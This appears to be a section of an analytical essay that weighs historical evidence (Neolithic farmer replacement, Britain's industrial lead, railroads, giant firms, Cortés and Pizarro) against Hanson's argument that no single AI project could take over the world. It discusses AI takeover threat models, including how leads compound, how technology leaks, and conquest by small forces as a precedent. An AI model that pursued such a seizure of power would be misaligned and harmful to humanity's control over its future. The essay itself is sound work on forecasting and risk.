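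Farmers from what is now western Turkey spread across Europe between about 6500 and 4000 BC. Olalde, Altena and colleagues (2026), in *Lasting Lower Rhine-Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion*, put the resulting turnover in ancestry at 70 to 100%. The change was especially abrupt in Denmark, where Allentoft, Sikora and colleagues (2024), in *100 ancient genomes show repeated population turnovers in Neolithic Denmark*, analyzed 100 skeletons spanning 7,300 years. Farmers arrived there about 5,900 years ago. Only some of the later farmers had ancestry from the Danish foragers, and it made up less than about 10% of their total ancestry. The foragers were largely replaced even though they had lived north of farming communities for a thousand years and had apparently exchanged axes with them.

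Farmers could have produced this result without conquest. *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion* (Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues, 2025) compared simulations with the genomes of 67 prehistoric people and estimated that the farmers' effective population, a measure based on genetic diversity, was three to seven times the foragers'. If the two groups had merged in those proportions, farmers would have supplied 75 to 88% of the ancestry. The groups actually mixed slowly, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that greater numbers could explain most of the turnover. In the best-fitting simulations, competition between the groups was limited.

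An older simulation, in *Bayesian estimation of partial population continuity using ancient DNA* (2018), comes much closer to Hanson's range. It attributes only 25% of the ancestry of late Neolithic central Europeans to Anatolia and the Near East. But even this simulation attributes just 9% to the foragers of central Europe itself. It attributes most of the rest to foragers elsewhere in western Europe, whom the farmers had absorbed on the way.

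Foragers did better where the land was less suited to farming. In the wetlands of the lower Rhine and Meuse, Olalde and colleagues found about 50% forager ancestry, which lasted some 3,000 years longer than in most of Europe. All 43 early and middle Neolithic men in the sample had Y chromosomes typical of foragers, while 50 of 71 maternal lineages came from farmers. Forager communities had apparently taken in farmer women and learned from them. *Genetic continuity, isolation, and gene flow* describes a population farther east, in the lower Dnipro valley of Ukraine, that persisted for 4,000 years, through the whole Neolithic.

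The extremes are even wider in Africa. Bantu-speaking farmers began to spread from western Africa about 5,000 to 4,000 years ago. *Whole genomes from Angola and Mozambique inform about the origins and dispersals* estimates that they contributed 99% of the ancestry in its present-day samples from Angola and 97% in those from Mozambique. By contrast, *BaTwa populations from Zambia retain ancestry of past hunter-gatherer groups* finds that the BaTwa still carry forager ancestry.

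Many North African foragers persisted after farming arrived. *High continuity of forager ancestry in the Neolithic of the eastern Maghreb* (Lipson, Ringbauer and colleagues, 2025) found that two Neolithic people from one Tunisian site had about 92% local ancestry, and three others there had about 76%. In Morocco, European farmers contributed around 80% of the ancestry at one site and almost none at a nearby site about two centuries later. *Northwest African Neolithic initiated by migrants from Iberia and Levant* concludes that migrants introduced farming there and that local groups rapidly adopted it, which is the process Hanson had in mind.

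According to *Reconstructing the west-east genetic division in Indonesia using ancient genomes*, nobody has yet recovered DNA from western Indonesia that predates farming, so researchers cannot directly measure how much of the earlier population survived there, including on Bali.

### Whether the downward trend survives

These studies keep the order of Hanson's series but make the drop from the first humans to the first farmers much smaller. In Denmark and Mozambique, farmers replaced the earlier inhabitants nearly as completely as modern humans replaced the Neanderthals in Europe. The stronger evidence for a decline is that people invented farming independently in several parts of the world, including China and Mexico, so no single group of farmers could become the ancestors of nearly everyone. Even in the Near East, the first farmers were not one expanding lineage. *Late Pleistocene human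 genome suggests a local origin for the first farmers* indicates that the foragers of central Anatolia took up farming themselves.

Later arrivals sometimes replaced the first farmers in a region. In Denmark, the first farmers' ancestry dominated for fewer than 50 generations before people descended from steppe herders replaced most of them. In Great Britain, Olalde and colleagues estimate that newcomers replaced 90 to 100% of the local farmers' ancestry after about 2500 BC. The share of early farmer ancestry in modern Europeans can therefore be low even where the foragers had almost vanished. The newcomers were not starting a new growth mode, and Allentoft and colleagues suggest that plague and violence may already have weakened the Danish farmers. One population can therefore displace another for reasons that have little to do with innovation.

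This series is weak evidence about AI. Three transitions would fall in descending order by chance one time in six. Counting descendants also exaggerates the early leads, because most family lines die out by chance in a population that hardly grows. In a constant population with 5,000 women, chance alone would on average leave a single unbroken line of mothers and daughters after about 10,000 generations. That is about 250,000 years, or roughly one forager doubling, and the surviving line need not have had any advantage.

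Descendants are also a poor measure of economic share for the industrial revolution, where Hanson finds the smallest lead. While nearly everyone lived close to subsistence, a group with half the people had roughly half the output. This stopped being true with industry, because families in the richest countries had fewer children as their incomes rose. Hanson noted that the industrial leaders had gained more in GDP than in descendants. A commenter on his post objected that what matters is inequality of power, which neither GDP nor descendants captures.

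## Britain and the Industrial Revolution

Britain was the first country to industrialize. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that its share of gross world product, excluding its colonies, rose from 2.9% in 1700 to 5.2% in 1820 and 9.0% in 1870, then fell to 8.2% in 1913 (Maddison 2003, *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD*). Western Europe's share, including Britain's, was 21.9%, 23.0%, 33.0% and 33.0% in the same years.

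The ratio of Britain's share to everyone else's combined share rose from 0.030 in 1700 to 0.099 in 1870, a 3.3-fold increase, or 1.7 doublings, in 170 years. Britain gained fastest between 1820 and 1870, when it outgrew the rest of the world by about 1.2% a year. At that pace the ratio would double every 59 years and Britain would have matched everyone else combined in about 2067, but its share began to fall after 1870.

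About half of the rise in Britain's share of world output between 1700 and 1870 came from population, which grew from 1.4% to 2.5% of the world's total. The other half came from income per person, which was already twice the world average in 1700, before Britain industrialized, and reached 3.6 times the average by 1870.

Manufacturing shifted much faster. The table shows the economic historian Paul Bairoch's estimates of each place's percentage of the world's industrial output, as reported in *Industrialization* (Crafts, 2014).

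| Year | Britain | Western Europe, including Britain | United States | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 1.9 | 17.1 | 0.1 | 32.8 | 24.5 |
| 1830 | 9.5 | 27.6 | 2.5 | 29.8 | 17.6 |
| 1860 | 19.9 | 45.3 | 7.2 | 19.5 | 8.6 |
| 1880 | 22.9 | 52.9 | 14.7 | 12.5 | 2.7 |
| 1913 | 13.6 | 47.5 | 32.0 | 3.6 | 1.4 |

The ratio of Britain's manufacturing output to the rest of the world's grew about 15-fold between 1750 and 1880, or nearly four doublings. Between 1830 and 1860 it was doubling every 24 years.

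Britain looks even more dominant in narrower markets. It had 43% of the world's manufactured exports in 1850. Lancashire alone had about 46% of the world's cotton spindles, and Bairoch estimated that British factories produced some two-thirds of the output of the new-technology industries. But these industries were a small part of the economy. Even in Britain, textiles, metals and machine-making employed only 13.4% of workers in 1851. Much of the gain also went to buyers through lower prices. McCloskey's *Britain, China, and the Irrelevance of Stage Theories* (2009) reports that a piece of cotton cloth that sold for 70 or 80 shillings in the 1780s cost around 5 shillings by the 1850s. Britain led the world in the most important new technology of its time but still produced less than a tenth of world output.

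### How far the early figures could be wrong

Maddison warned that his estimates for years before 1820 rest on weaker documents and more conjecture. The estimates also depend on the prices used to compare countries, and *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy* examines the biases that three different price benchmarks introduce before 1940. Bairoch's figures may be even less reliable. Maddison complained that Bairoch often relied on unpublished "personal estimates" and advised taking his results for Asia "with a pinch of salt". Asia made up most of world manufacturing in 1750, so any error in its estimates also changes Britain's share.

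The biggest dispute is about China. Maddison thought income per person in Western Europe was twice China's by 1820, while Bairoch thought the two were about equal in 1800. If the true figure for China in 1820 were twice Maddison's, Britain's share that year would be 3.9% instead of 5.2%. Assuming the 1870 figures are right, the ratio of Britain's economy to the rest of the world's would then have doubled every 39 years rather than every 59. That is noticeably faster, but still far too slow for a takeover within a few years.

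Historians also disagree about when growth sped up. Crafts finds that British output grew by less than 2% a year until about 1830. McCloskey thinks this estimate is too low, because it implies almost no progress in industries such as glass and chemicals, where other evidence shows plenty. GGDC's *The Maddison Project* (2024) dates the acceleration in world growth to after 1820.

### Hanson's count of descendants

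Hanson used descendants to measure the gains from industry, as he had for the first humans and the first farmers. In *History of Transition Inequality*, he wrote that Western Europe had about 18% of world population in 1500 and has about 4% today. He thought it unlikely that more than half of the people now alive descend from the Western Europeans of 1500, and concluded that those Europeans had gained "less than a relative factor of 2.5".

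Hanson's upper limit should be 2.8 rather than 2.5, since half divided by 18% is 2.8. The 18% also seems to come from the wrong table. Maddison estimates that Western Europe had 17.8% of world output in 1500 but only 13.1% of world population, and using the population share raises the limit to 3.8. The 4% looks low as well, since Maddison's estimate for 2001 is 6.4%.

But one half is a very generous limit. In 2001, Western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and all of Latin America had 20.5% of the world's people. If all of them counted as descendants, and nobody elsewhere did, the gain would be only about 1.6. This figure is rough, because many of them have mostly African, Asian or Native American ancestry, and some people elsewhere have European ancestors. It still supports Hanson's conclusion that Western Europeans gained little in numbers.

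Hanson also argued that Britain gained little on its neighbors. In *Britain Was Too Small*, he quoted an *American Economic Review* paper that used a model of world trade. It estimated that if Britain had lost access to foreign markets and raw materials, its income per person would have risen by 5% between the 1760s and the 1850s, instead of 45%. He concluded that the unit that industrialized was Western Europe, and that it gained more on outsiders than Britain gained on the rest of Western Europe.

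Maddison's figures support this only for the later period. Between 1820 and 1913, British output rose by 13% relative to the rest of Western Europe, while Western European output rose by 65% relative to the rest of the world. But between 1700 and 1820, Britain nearly doubled its output relative to its neighbors, while Western European output hardly rose relative to the rest of the world. Most of Britain's gain on its neighbors therefore came before steam power raised productivity much.

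The trade model is good evidence that Britain depended on others, as Hanson expects. But according to the quoted passage, British military power also secured "easy British access" to markets around the world. A leader that needs other people's cotton and customers can trade with them on equal terms or use force to set the terms.

### Output, weapons and territory

The industrial revolution looks much more like a takeover when measured by output and political control rather than by descendants. Western Europe and the countries that its settlers came to dominate (the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) produced 22% of gross world product in 1700 and 54% in 1913. Asia's share, excluding Japan, fell from 58% to 22% over the same period.

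Much of Asia stagnated while the West grew. By Maddison's estimates, China's total output was only 6% higher in 1913 than in 1820. India's industrial output per person fell from 7 in 1750 to 2 in 1913 on Bairoch's index, which Macmillan's *A History of Western Society* reproduces. Indian weavers had once outcompeted British ones, but cheap transport let British mills sell to the Indian weavers' customers. Britain thus gained share partly because production elsewhere shrank.

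Territory changed hands on an even larger scale, and after the First World War the British Empire covered about a quarter of the world's land. Counting India alone raises the share of world output under British rule in 1870 from 9.0% to 21.1%, although governing a territory is not the same as owning what it produces. Industry gave the European powers steamships, railways and mass-produced guns, which made distant countries much easier to conquer and hold.

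This reading also has weaknesses. Spain and Portugal conquered much of the Americas centuries before the steam engine, so industry cannot explain all of Europe's expansion. The conquerors were also rivals who armed against one another, and although Europe as a whole came to dominate, no European government could command the others.

### The blacksmith and the continent

Industry needed thousands of inventions and thousands of people working in thousands of places, so it is silly to imagine one medieval blacksmith inventing it, forging it himself and ordering his town to bow down. Hanson compares a lone AI project to this blacksmith, whom someone in the year 1000 might have pictured if they knew that industry was coming, that it would be powerful and that it involved iron and coal.

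A commenter on Hanson's blog agreed that no blacksmith took over the world, but pointed out that Europe more or less did. Maddison's estimates show how much the evidence for dominance depends on what counts as a single actor.

| Unit | Share of gross world product in 1700 (%) | Share in 1913 (%) | Growth of its ratio to the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 2.9 | 8.2 | 3.0-fold |
| Britain and the four settler countries | 3.1 | 29.6 | 13-fold |
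| United States alone | 0.1 | 18.9 | about 160-fold |
| Western Europe | 21.9 | 33.0 | 1.8-fold |
| Western Europe and the four settler countries | 22.1 | 54.4 | 4.2-fold |

Individual firms and inventors had shares of gross world product too small to include in the table. If the 13.4% of British workers employed in textiles, metals and machine-making were as productive as the average British worker, they would have produced about 1.2% of gross world product when Britain's share peaked at 9.0%. Thousands of firms shared this output. Even a giant firm with a tenth of it would have produced only 0.12% of gross world product. An inventor could get rich from a patent, but only by selling or licensing machines to people who then shared in the benefits.

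Leaks explain much of the difference between units. When one Manchester mill copied another's machines, the original owner lost a lead but Britain did not. Britain lost part of its lead when a mill in Belgium copied them, though Western Europe as a whole did not. Larger units also depended less on outsiders. A mill bought its coal, cotton and machines from others, whereas a continent could make most of what it used.

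The commenter suggested three possibilities for AI. If AI firms deal with one another as individuals did during industrialization, some will get rich without ruling anyone. If they behave more like countries, a few leading firms may dominate together and keep one another in check. If they are more like continents, one might take over. To resemble a continent, a project would have to keep its discoveries to itself and supply most of its own needs, which no industrial firm managed.

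Western Europe, however, already had more than a fifth of world output in 1700, and no country or region in the table began below 1% and ended above half. The United States came closest. Its output doubled more than seven times relative to the rest of the world's, the largest gain in the table, but this took two centuries, millions of immigrants and a huge amount of land taken from Native Americans. The United States also did not start the industrial revolution, and began by copying British machines.

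### How the machines got out

Britain tried to keep its technology at home. Parliament restricted exports of some textile equipment in 1695, and by 1799 its laws also covered skilled workers, metalworking tools and equipment for making paper, glass and pottery. Skilled mechanics could not legally leave the country until 1825, and the ban on exporting textile machinery lasted until 1843 (Macmillan, *Agents of Industrialization*). Many workers left anyway and introduced British methods abroad.

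Foreign governments encouraged them. ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer* gives the example of John Holker, a Catholic from near Manchester who opposed the ruling dynasty. Over several decades he collected British tools and product samples for the French government and persuaded experienced workers to move to France.

Jeremy (1977) studied the records of the Board of Trade, which coordinated the bans, and concluded in *Damming the Flood* that the policy became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce. Samuel Mearbeck, one of the emigrants he cites, reached Boston with a set of cutlery tools. Mearbeck wrote to his mother in 1817 that customs officers had asked how he got away without taking a false oath. He answered with a line from a satirical poem that blames the person who imposes an oath, and the officers laughed and wrote it down. Smugglers also moved heavy machines through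 major ports. They could even buy insurance against discovery, according to *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a short commentary on Jeremy's research.

Secrecy slowed the followers, but some countries were also late because copying did not yet pay. The spinning jenny, an early machine for spinning cotton, saved labor, so it was worth most where wages were high. Crafts cites an estimate that buying one in the 1770s returned 38% a year in England, 2.5% in France and minus 5.2% in India. He adds that the French return would have been 24% if the machine had cost as little there as in England.

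Bairoch's index, which sets British industrial output per person in 1900 at 100, shows roughly how long other countries took to catch up with Britain. Germany reached 25 in 1880, fifty years after Britain did. In 1913 Germany was at 85 and Belgium at 88, close to Britain's 87 in 1880, so both were a little over thirty years behind. France was more than fifty years behind, and Italy more than eighty. The United States overtook Britain between 1900 and 1913. McCloskey argues that latecomers need not repeat every stage, because they can borrow finished technology, and that a country with favorable attitudes to business can reach modern living standards in a couple of generations.

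Yudkowsky accepts that leaks between countries matter. He has asked why the leading economy does not keep pulling further ahead of the next one if knowledge helps people produce more knowledge, and he answers that improvements in one country soon spread to others.

A lead can nevertheless last after the secrets behind it have spread. Lancashire still had about 46% of the world's cotton spindles in 1903, even though anyone could buy the machines and its wages were six times Japan's. Crafts attributes this to a dense cluster of suppliers, skilled workers and marketing experts that was hard to reproduce elsewhere. But the county's many competing firms shared this advantage.

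Followers also copy some things much faster than others. According to McCloskey, Europeans took about 1,500 years to adopt Chinese papermaking but only about 50 to adopt the gun. If an AI project seemed about to win a decisive strategic advantage, its rivals would have a similarly strong reason to hurry.

The faster the leader is growing, the more a follower's delay matters, although *Culture and the Great Escape* suggests that the question of who industrialized first "pales into insignificance" on the scale of human history. Britain's closest followers were roughly 30 to 50 years behind. In that time, Britain's ratio to the rest of the world could double less than once in total output, and once or twice in manufacturing. In the one-year takeoff described earlier, the project's ratio doubles every 27 days, so even a three-month lead would allow more than three doublings. Leaks as slow as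 those of the nineteenth century would not stop such a project, and even the much faster leaks between today's software companies might come too late.

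## Railways, electricity, computing and the companies that sold them

Britain's rise in the nineteenth century drew on hundreds of inventions. A lone AI project would rely mainly on one, so it matters how much a single technology has added to an economy and how much of the gain its owners kept.

### What the railroads saved

In the early 1960s the economist Robert Fogel proposed measuring an innovation by its social saving, which is how much extra society would have to pay to do the same things without it. If P₀ is the price under the old technology, P₁ the price under the new one and Q₁ the quantity people buy at the new price, then

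social saving = (P₀ − P₁) × Q₁.

If a million people pay $8 for something that used to cost $10, the social saving is $2 million. Leunig (2010) uses this example in *Social savings*, a review of the method and its critics.

Fogel pointed out that a railroad only slightly cheaper than a canal could take all of the canal's traffic and still add almost nothing to national income. The spread of railroads therefore didn't show that they were vital to American growth, as historians had tended to assume. He estimated the social saving from railroads, meaning the extra cost of moving the railroad freight of 1890 by water and wagon instead. If wagons had been the only alternative, the saving would have exceeded a third of national income. With canals available, the saving on farm products shipped between regions was about 1%. Fogel also used maps to plan 37 more canals, totaling 5,000 miles, that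 he thought would have paid for themselves. His upper limit for all freight, excluding passengers, was 4.7% of gross national product (GNP).

The formula gives an upper limit because it assumes that people would have shipped just as much at the old price. They would have shipped less, giving up the shipments they valued least. If doubling the price halves the quantity, the benefit to users is 69% of the social saving when the innovation cuts the price in half, and 26% when it cuts the price to a tenth. Fogel later calculated that this correction would lower his agricultural estimate by 28%.

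Other critics thought Fogel's figure was too low. Cheap transport lets a factory sell to distant towns, and as the factory grows, its costs per unit may fall. The social saving leaves out this benefit. According to Leunig, the economist Paul David suggested that such benefits could be ten times the social saving but named no industries where this had happened.

Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, found a related effect in county records from the US Census of Manufactures. Many counties were using too few workers and materials, in the sense that another dollar spent on them would have produced more than a dollar of goods. Railroads encouraged these counties to expand without making them more efficient. If the US population had stayed the same, losing the railroads in 1890 would have lowered national productivity by 5.5%, on top of a direct loss of 2.7% that Hornbeck and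 Rotemberg take from Fogel. If fewer people had come to the country, the loss could have been 14% with a population a third smaller, or 27% with one 66% smaller, which Hornbeck and Rotemberg consider an extreme case.

An innovation can matter much more to one group than to the whole economy. Donaldson and Hornbeck's *Railroads and American Economic Growth* estimates that American farmland would have lost 64% of its value without railroads, an annual loss equal to only 3.2% of GNP. Even by the 27% estimate, American railroads added at most about 5% to gross world product, because the United States produced less than a fifth of it at the time.

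### How long steam, electricity and computers took

Growth accounting asks a different question: how much of the growth that actually happened came through a given technology? It counts the new machines that people bought and the improvement in making or running them. The second part uses total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labor and capital that went into it. In simplified form,

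contribution to growth = (income share of the new machines × growth in machines per worker) + (output share of the industry × its productivity growth).

Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated how much steam contributed to growth in Britain. Between 1850 and 1870, stationary steam engines earned about 1.2% of national income, and steam horsepower per worker grew 5.2% a year. Multiplying the two gives 0.06 percentage points of growth a year. Cheaper steam power added another 0.06 points, and railways, which also ran on steam, added 0.26. The total of 0.38 points a year was steam's peak contribution, up from 0.02 or less before 1830.

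James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, about 80 years before steam had its largest effect. Early engines burned so much coal that water power stayed cheaper for most users, and steam did not match water as a source of power until 1830. High-pressure engines, which used far less coal, made economic sense in textile mills only after a better boiler appeared in the 1840s. Even in 1870, mining and cotton mills used almost half of all steam power, and farms used hardly any. Crafts's figures, added up, imply that steam raised British output per worker by about 23% from 1760 to 1910.

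Electricity and information technology had larger effects. The table uses estimates from *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001), an earlier paper that covers slightly different periods for steam.

| Technology | Place and period | Percentage points added to yearly growth | Share of growth in output per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | Britain, 1830–60 | 0.26 | 24% |
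| Electricity | United States, 1899–1929 | 0.56 | 28% |
| Electricity | United States, 1919–29 | 0.98 | 47% |
| Information technology | United States, 1974–90 | 0.69 | 30% |
| Information technology | United States, 1991–95 | 0.79 | 55% |
| Information technology | United States, 1996–2000 | 1.86 | 56% |

Electricity's main boost came in the 1920s, about 40 years after the first commercial power stations. Factories first had to give each machine its own motor, which let them rearrange the whole building. Crafts attributes about 0.7 of the 0.98 points in the 1920s to this kind of reorganization. Other technologies also required reorganization, according to IMF (2025): steam meant moving workers into factories, and computers meant changing how firms handle administration.

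Computers were adding a fair amount to growth by the 1970s and 1980s, although the economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that they were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Their contribution surged in the late 1990s, more than 40 years after the first commercial computers. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2013), in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?*, found that information technology still contributed significantly after 2004, but less than in the decade before.

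These estimates are rough. Growth accounting gives a technology credit for all the investment in it, even though people would have invested some of that money elsewhere. It also misses many indirect benefits. American statisticians adjusted computer prices for improvements in quality, which nobody has done for steam engines. Crafts thinks removing this adjustment would take a little under 0.2 points off the figures for information technology before 1995, leaving it well ahead of steam and about level with electricity.

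Even the largest growth boost in the table is slow compared with a local takeoff. If only the United States had received the full 1.86 percentage points, its output would have taken about 38 years to double relative to everyone else's.

The delays are weaker evidence because they seem to have become shorter, and a technology that helped people reorganize their work might shorten them again. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, argues that the most important part of the Industrial Revolution was a new method of invention, which sped up technological progress in the long run. Crafts thinks AI could do the same by making research more productive.

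### What the innovators kept

Using data for 1948 to 2001, the economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators captured about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations. When an innovation lowers the cost of making something, the saving goes either to buyers, as a lower price, or to the seller, as extra profit. Nordhaus therefore compared productivity growth with profits and prices across the economy outside farming. He concluded that innovators initially kept about 7% of the gain and that their extra profits then shrank by about 20% a year as competitors caught up.

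A simple formula shows how 7% turns into 2.2%. Suppose society benefits from an innovation forever, and let d be the rate at which one discounts future benefits, after allowing for growth in the market. The innovator's share of the total value is then

7% × d / (d + 20%).

With d at 9%, this gives 2.2%. With d at 3%, it gives 0.9%, because the distant future, when the innovator no longer earns anything extra, counts for more. *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005) gives separate estimates for major industries and again finds that innovators kept only a tiny fraction.

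The estimate is an average for a whole economy, so a few companies could have kept much more. It also depends on what counts as an innovation. Much productivity growth comes from managers and workers slowly learning to do things better, which nobody could have patented. Profits also rise and fall for many reasons other than innovation, so it is hard to isolate the part that innovation causes.

The railroads give a more direct comparison. Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that the $8 billion invested in them returned 48% a year to society in 1890, but only 3.5% to the railroads' owners and lenders, who therefore kept about 7% of the benefit. Their share was $285 million, or roughly 2.4% of American GNP, split among many companies. The 7% figure relies on an extreme case in which the population would have been much smaller without railroads. If the social benefit was lower than estimated, the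 railroads kept a larger share of it.

Studies of corporate research find that companies keep a much larger share of the gains than Nordhaus did. Morck (2021), in *Kindleberger Cycles & Economic Growth*, puts the typical return to the company at 10 to 20% a year and the return to society at well over 40%, which implies that companies keep somewhat less than half. The gap is widest in pharmaceuticals, while some estimates for aerospace and machinery put the company's return above society's. These findings and Nordhaus's can both be right, because the studies measure the return on research spending, whereas Nordhaus measured the gains from all productivity growth, including growth that did not come from paid research. Morck also cites evidence that important new technologies usually start to benefit an innovator's rivals within two years.

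The capture rate limits how large an innovator can become by selling its invention. Suppose an innovation makes the world economy G times as large, and a company that started from almost nothing keeps a fraction c of the gain. Its share of the new economy is

c × (G − 1) / G,

which is always less than c. If c is 2.2%, doubling the world economy gives the company a share of 1.1%, and even a hundredfold increase leaves it below 2.2%. To reach half of the world economy, the company would have to keep more than half of everything its invention added. No estimate of average capture for the whole economy is that high.

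A company that refused to sell its invention might keep much more of the gains, as UberTool planned to do. But an oil company or a carmaker cannot easily use a better refinery or engine to take over other industries.

### The largest companies

At its peak around 1880, John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil refined about 90% of American oil. Its profits reached roughly $80 million a year in the mid-1900s, when American GNP was about $30 billion. Even with a generous allowance for wages and depreciation, its value added was probably only about 0.5% of the American economy, or 0.1% of gross world product. Its share was small because oil refining, which it controlled almost completely, was a tiny part of the economy.

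The next table gives rough figures for four later companies. The value-added figures are based on assumed shares of revenue: about half for General Motors, four-fifths for Microsoft, a quarter for Walmart and 70% for Nvidia. The figures for General Motors are based on a US share of a quarter of gross world product in 1955, which is close to Maddison's estimates. The figures for the other three companies use market exchange rates.

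| Company and financial year | Revenue | Revenue divided by gross world product | Economic share (value added) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors, 1955 | $12.4 billion | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Microsoft, to June 2000 | $23 billion | 0.07% | 0.05% |
| Walmart, to January 2026 | $713 billion | 0.6% | 0.15% |
| Nvidia, to January 2026 | $216 billion | 0.18% | 0.13% |

Walmart and Amazon are the world's largest companies by revenue, each with sales of a little over $700 billion. Other companies make most of what Walmart sells, so General Motors had a considerably larger share of the world economy in 1955 than Walmart has now. But even General Motors would have had to double about eight times relative to the rest of the world to reach half of the total.

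Ranking companies by market value gives very different results. Microsoft was worth about $600 billion at the end of 1999, or 1.8% of that year's gross world product, although its economic share was only about 0.05%. Nvidia, which designs chips for training and running AI systems, was the most valuable company at the start of 2026, at about $4.5 trillion. That is 3.8% of a year's gross world product but only about 1.1% of the world's productive capital, which is the fairer comparison. The AI laboratories that buy these chips have high market values but much smaller revenues.

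Competition had weakened Standard Oil well before the US Supreme Court broke it into 34 companies in 1911. After drillers found huge amounts of oil in Texas in 1901, new firms such as Gulf and Texaco grew quickly. By the time of the ruling, Standard Oil was still very large and profitable, but its share of American refining had fallen to less than two-thirds.

General Motors sold about half of all new cars in the United States in the 1950s, and its executives worried that a larger share would provoke an antitrust suit. Foreign competitors did more damage. Toyota and others learned to build better cars at lower cost, while General Motors had promised pensions and health care to a growing number of retired workers. By the time it went bankrupt in 2009, its share of the American market had fallen to about a fifth.

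In 2000 a judge ordered Microsoft to split in two, but an appeals court reversed the order the following year. Its Windows system ran on more than 90% of personal computers, but this did not help it much in smartphones, where Apple and Google won. Microsoft nevertheless recovered, and its revenue in the year to June 2025 was $282 billion, or 0.24% of gross world product. Relative to the world economy, its revenue had not quite quadrupled in 25 years.

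Nvidia has grown far faster. Its revenue rose eightfold, or about three doublings, in the three years to January 2026. At that pace, its revenue would equal half of the world economy in slightly under ten more years, but its yearly growth slowed from 126% to 65% over the same period. Nvidia also depends on other companies. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures its most advanced chips, and two of its largest customers, Google and Amazon, design their own chips.

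This sample includes only companies that succeeded. That makes the evidence stronger for Hanson's purposes, because even the greatest commercial successes stayed below 1% of the world economy. The evidence is weaker for a project that does not behave like a company, because all of these firms grew by selling to willing customers under governments that could break them up.

### Unequal inventions and smooth progress

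Hanson argues that leads are small partly because innovation rarely comes in large lumps. In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he recalled a chart of the best locomotive available in each year since about 1800, in which the biggest jumps made up only a small fraction of the total improvement. He accepted that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, was a lump, but thought it was no larger than others in the past 70 years of computing.

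In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson accepts that change often comes in jumps within a narrow technology, but argues that "lumpy local changes aggregate into smoother change over wider scopes". He reads Yudkowsky and Bostrom as expecting a few breakthroughs to transform the whole category of mental tasks, which he thinks would be stranger than a breakthrough that transformed all of transport or all of energy.

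Productivity in American semiconductor manufacturing rose by 49% a year between 1996 and 2000. But semiconductors were only 0.9% of output, so averaged across the whole economy, this added less than half a percentage point to growth. Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2019), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, studied 38 American industries between 1899 and 1941 and found that productivity growth was spread broadly among them. In an earlier version of the paper, they rejected the idea that four "great inventions" had caused most of this growth.

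But the value of individual inventions is extremely unequal. In 2000 the economists Frederic Scherer and Dietmar Harhoff found that, across eight sets of data on inventions and innovations, the top tenth earned between 48 and 93% of the total returns. Venture capital returns are similarly unequal. The investment firm Correlation Ventures examined more than 21,000 investments made between 2004 and 2013 and found that about 65% lost money and only 4% returned ten times the stake or more. Even citations, Hanson's favorite example, are quite unequal. The information scientist Per Seglen found that about 15% of papers received half of the citations.

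Both can be true because a top tenth may contain thousands of inventions. A takeover depends on how much the single largest one contributes, which is determined by the far end of the distribution. Suppose there are a million inventions and the top tenth account for 80% of the value. If the values follow a lognormal curve, in which the logarithms of the values form a bell curve, the best invention accounts for about 0.4% of the total. If they follow a power law, in which extreme values are much more common, the best one accounts for about 26%, or roughly sixty times as much.

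The evidence on patents favors the milder curve. Scherer, Harhoff and Katrin Vopel later found that a lognormal curve fitted the values of German patents best. But patent values measure what an invention was worth to its owner, which Nordhaus estimated is a small part of its value to society. Data on ordinary patents are also a poor guide to an event as rare as the invention of a machine that can do research, since a sample may not contain anything like it.

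A single technology can contribute more to economic growth than a single patent. Information technology accounted for more than half of American growth per person in the late 1990s, and electricity for almost half in the 1920s. But each included thousands of improvements by competing firms over several decades, so its large contribution to growth did not give any one firm a large lead.

Hanson's averaging argument also depends on jumps in different fields happening at different times. If 100 equally large industries each double their productivity in a different year, the economy grows by about 1% a year, but if they all do so in the same year, the economy doubles. Steam and electricity were useful in many industries, but engineers had to adapt them to each one separately, which spread the gains over decades. An AI that could do this adaptation itself might improve many fields at nearly the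 same time. The gains would still go to many companies if several of them had such an AI.

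## Small forces that took over large societies

General Motors and Nvidia grew by selling products. A group can also gain power by taking over existing land, people and tax systems, and its earlier share of the economy may then be a very poor guide to how much power it will gain. Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) used three conquests of the early 1500s to make this point about AI in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, an essay for AI Impacts.

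Kokotajlo was answering a common argument that an AI starting in a laboratory with almost no resources would need godlike technology to take over, because it would have to become stronger than the rest of the world combined. He thinks the conquistadors are counterexamples, because they won despite being vastly outnumbered, knowing little about the places they invaded and fighting among themselves.

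### Three conquests

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in the spring of 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon, though Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World* gives 600 men, 16 horses and ten cannon. The Aztec Empire had several million people, and its island capital, Tenochtitlan, had more than 200,000. Cortés found allies among peoples who resented Aztec rule, entered the capital and took the emperor hostage. When a Spanish governor sent a force twice as large to arrest him, Cortés defeated it and recruited the survivors. The Aztecs then rebelled and drove the Spaniards out with heavy losses. Cortés returned in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, and took the city after a three-month siege.

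Francisco Pizarro reached the even larger Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. An epidemic had killed the previous emperor, and his sons had fought a civil war over the succession. The winner, Atahualpa, agreed to meet Pizarro. According to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, Atahualpa had some 40,000 troops nearby and felt he had little to fear. The Spaniards ambushed him, collected a huge ransom in gold and executed him anyway. In 1533 they took the capital, Cuzco, with the help of local allies. They ruled through a puppet emperor, Manco Inca. He later rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake Cuzco. Inca resistance lasted until 1572.

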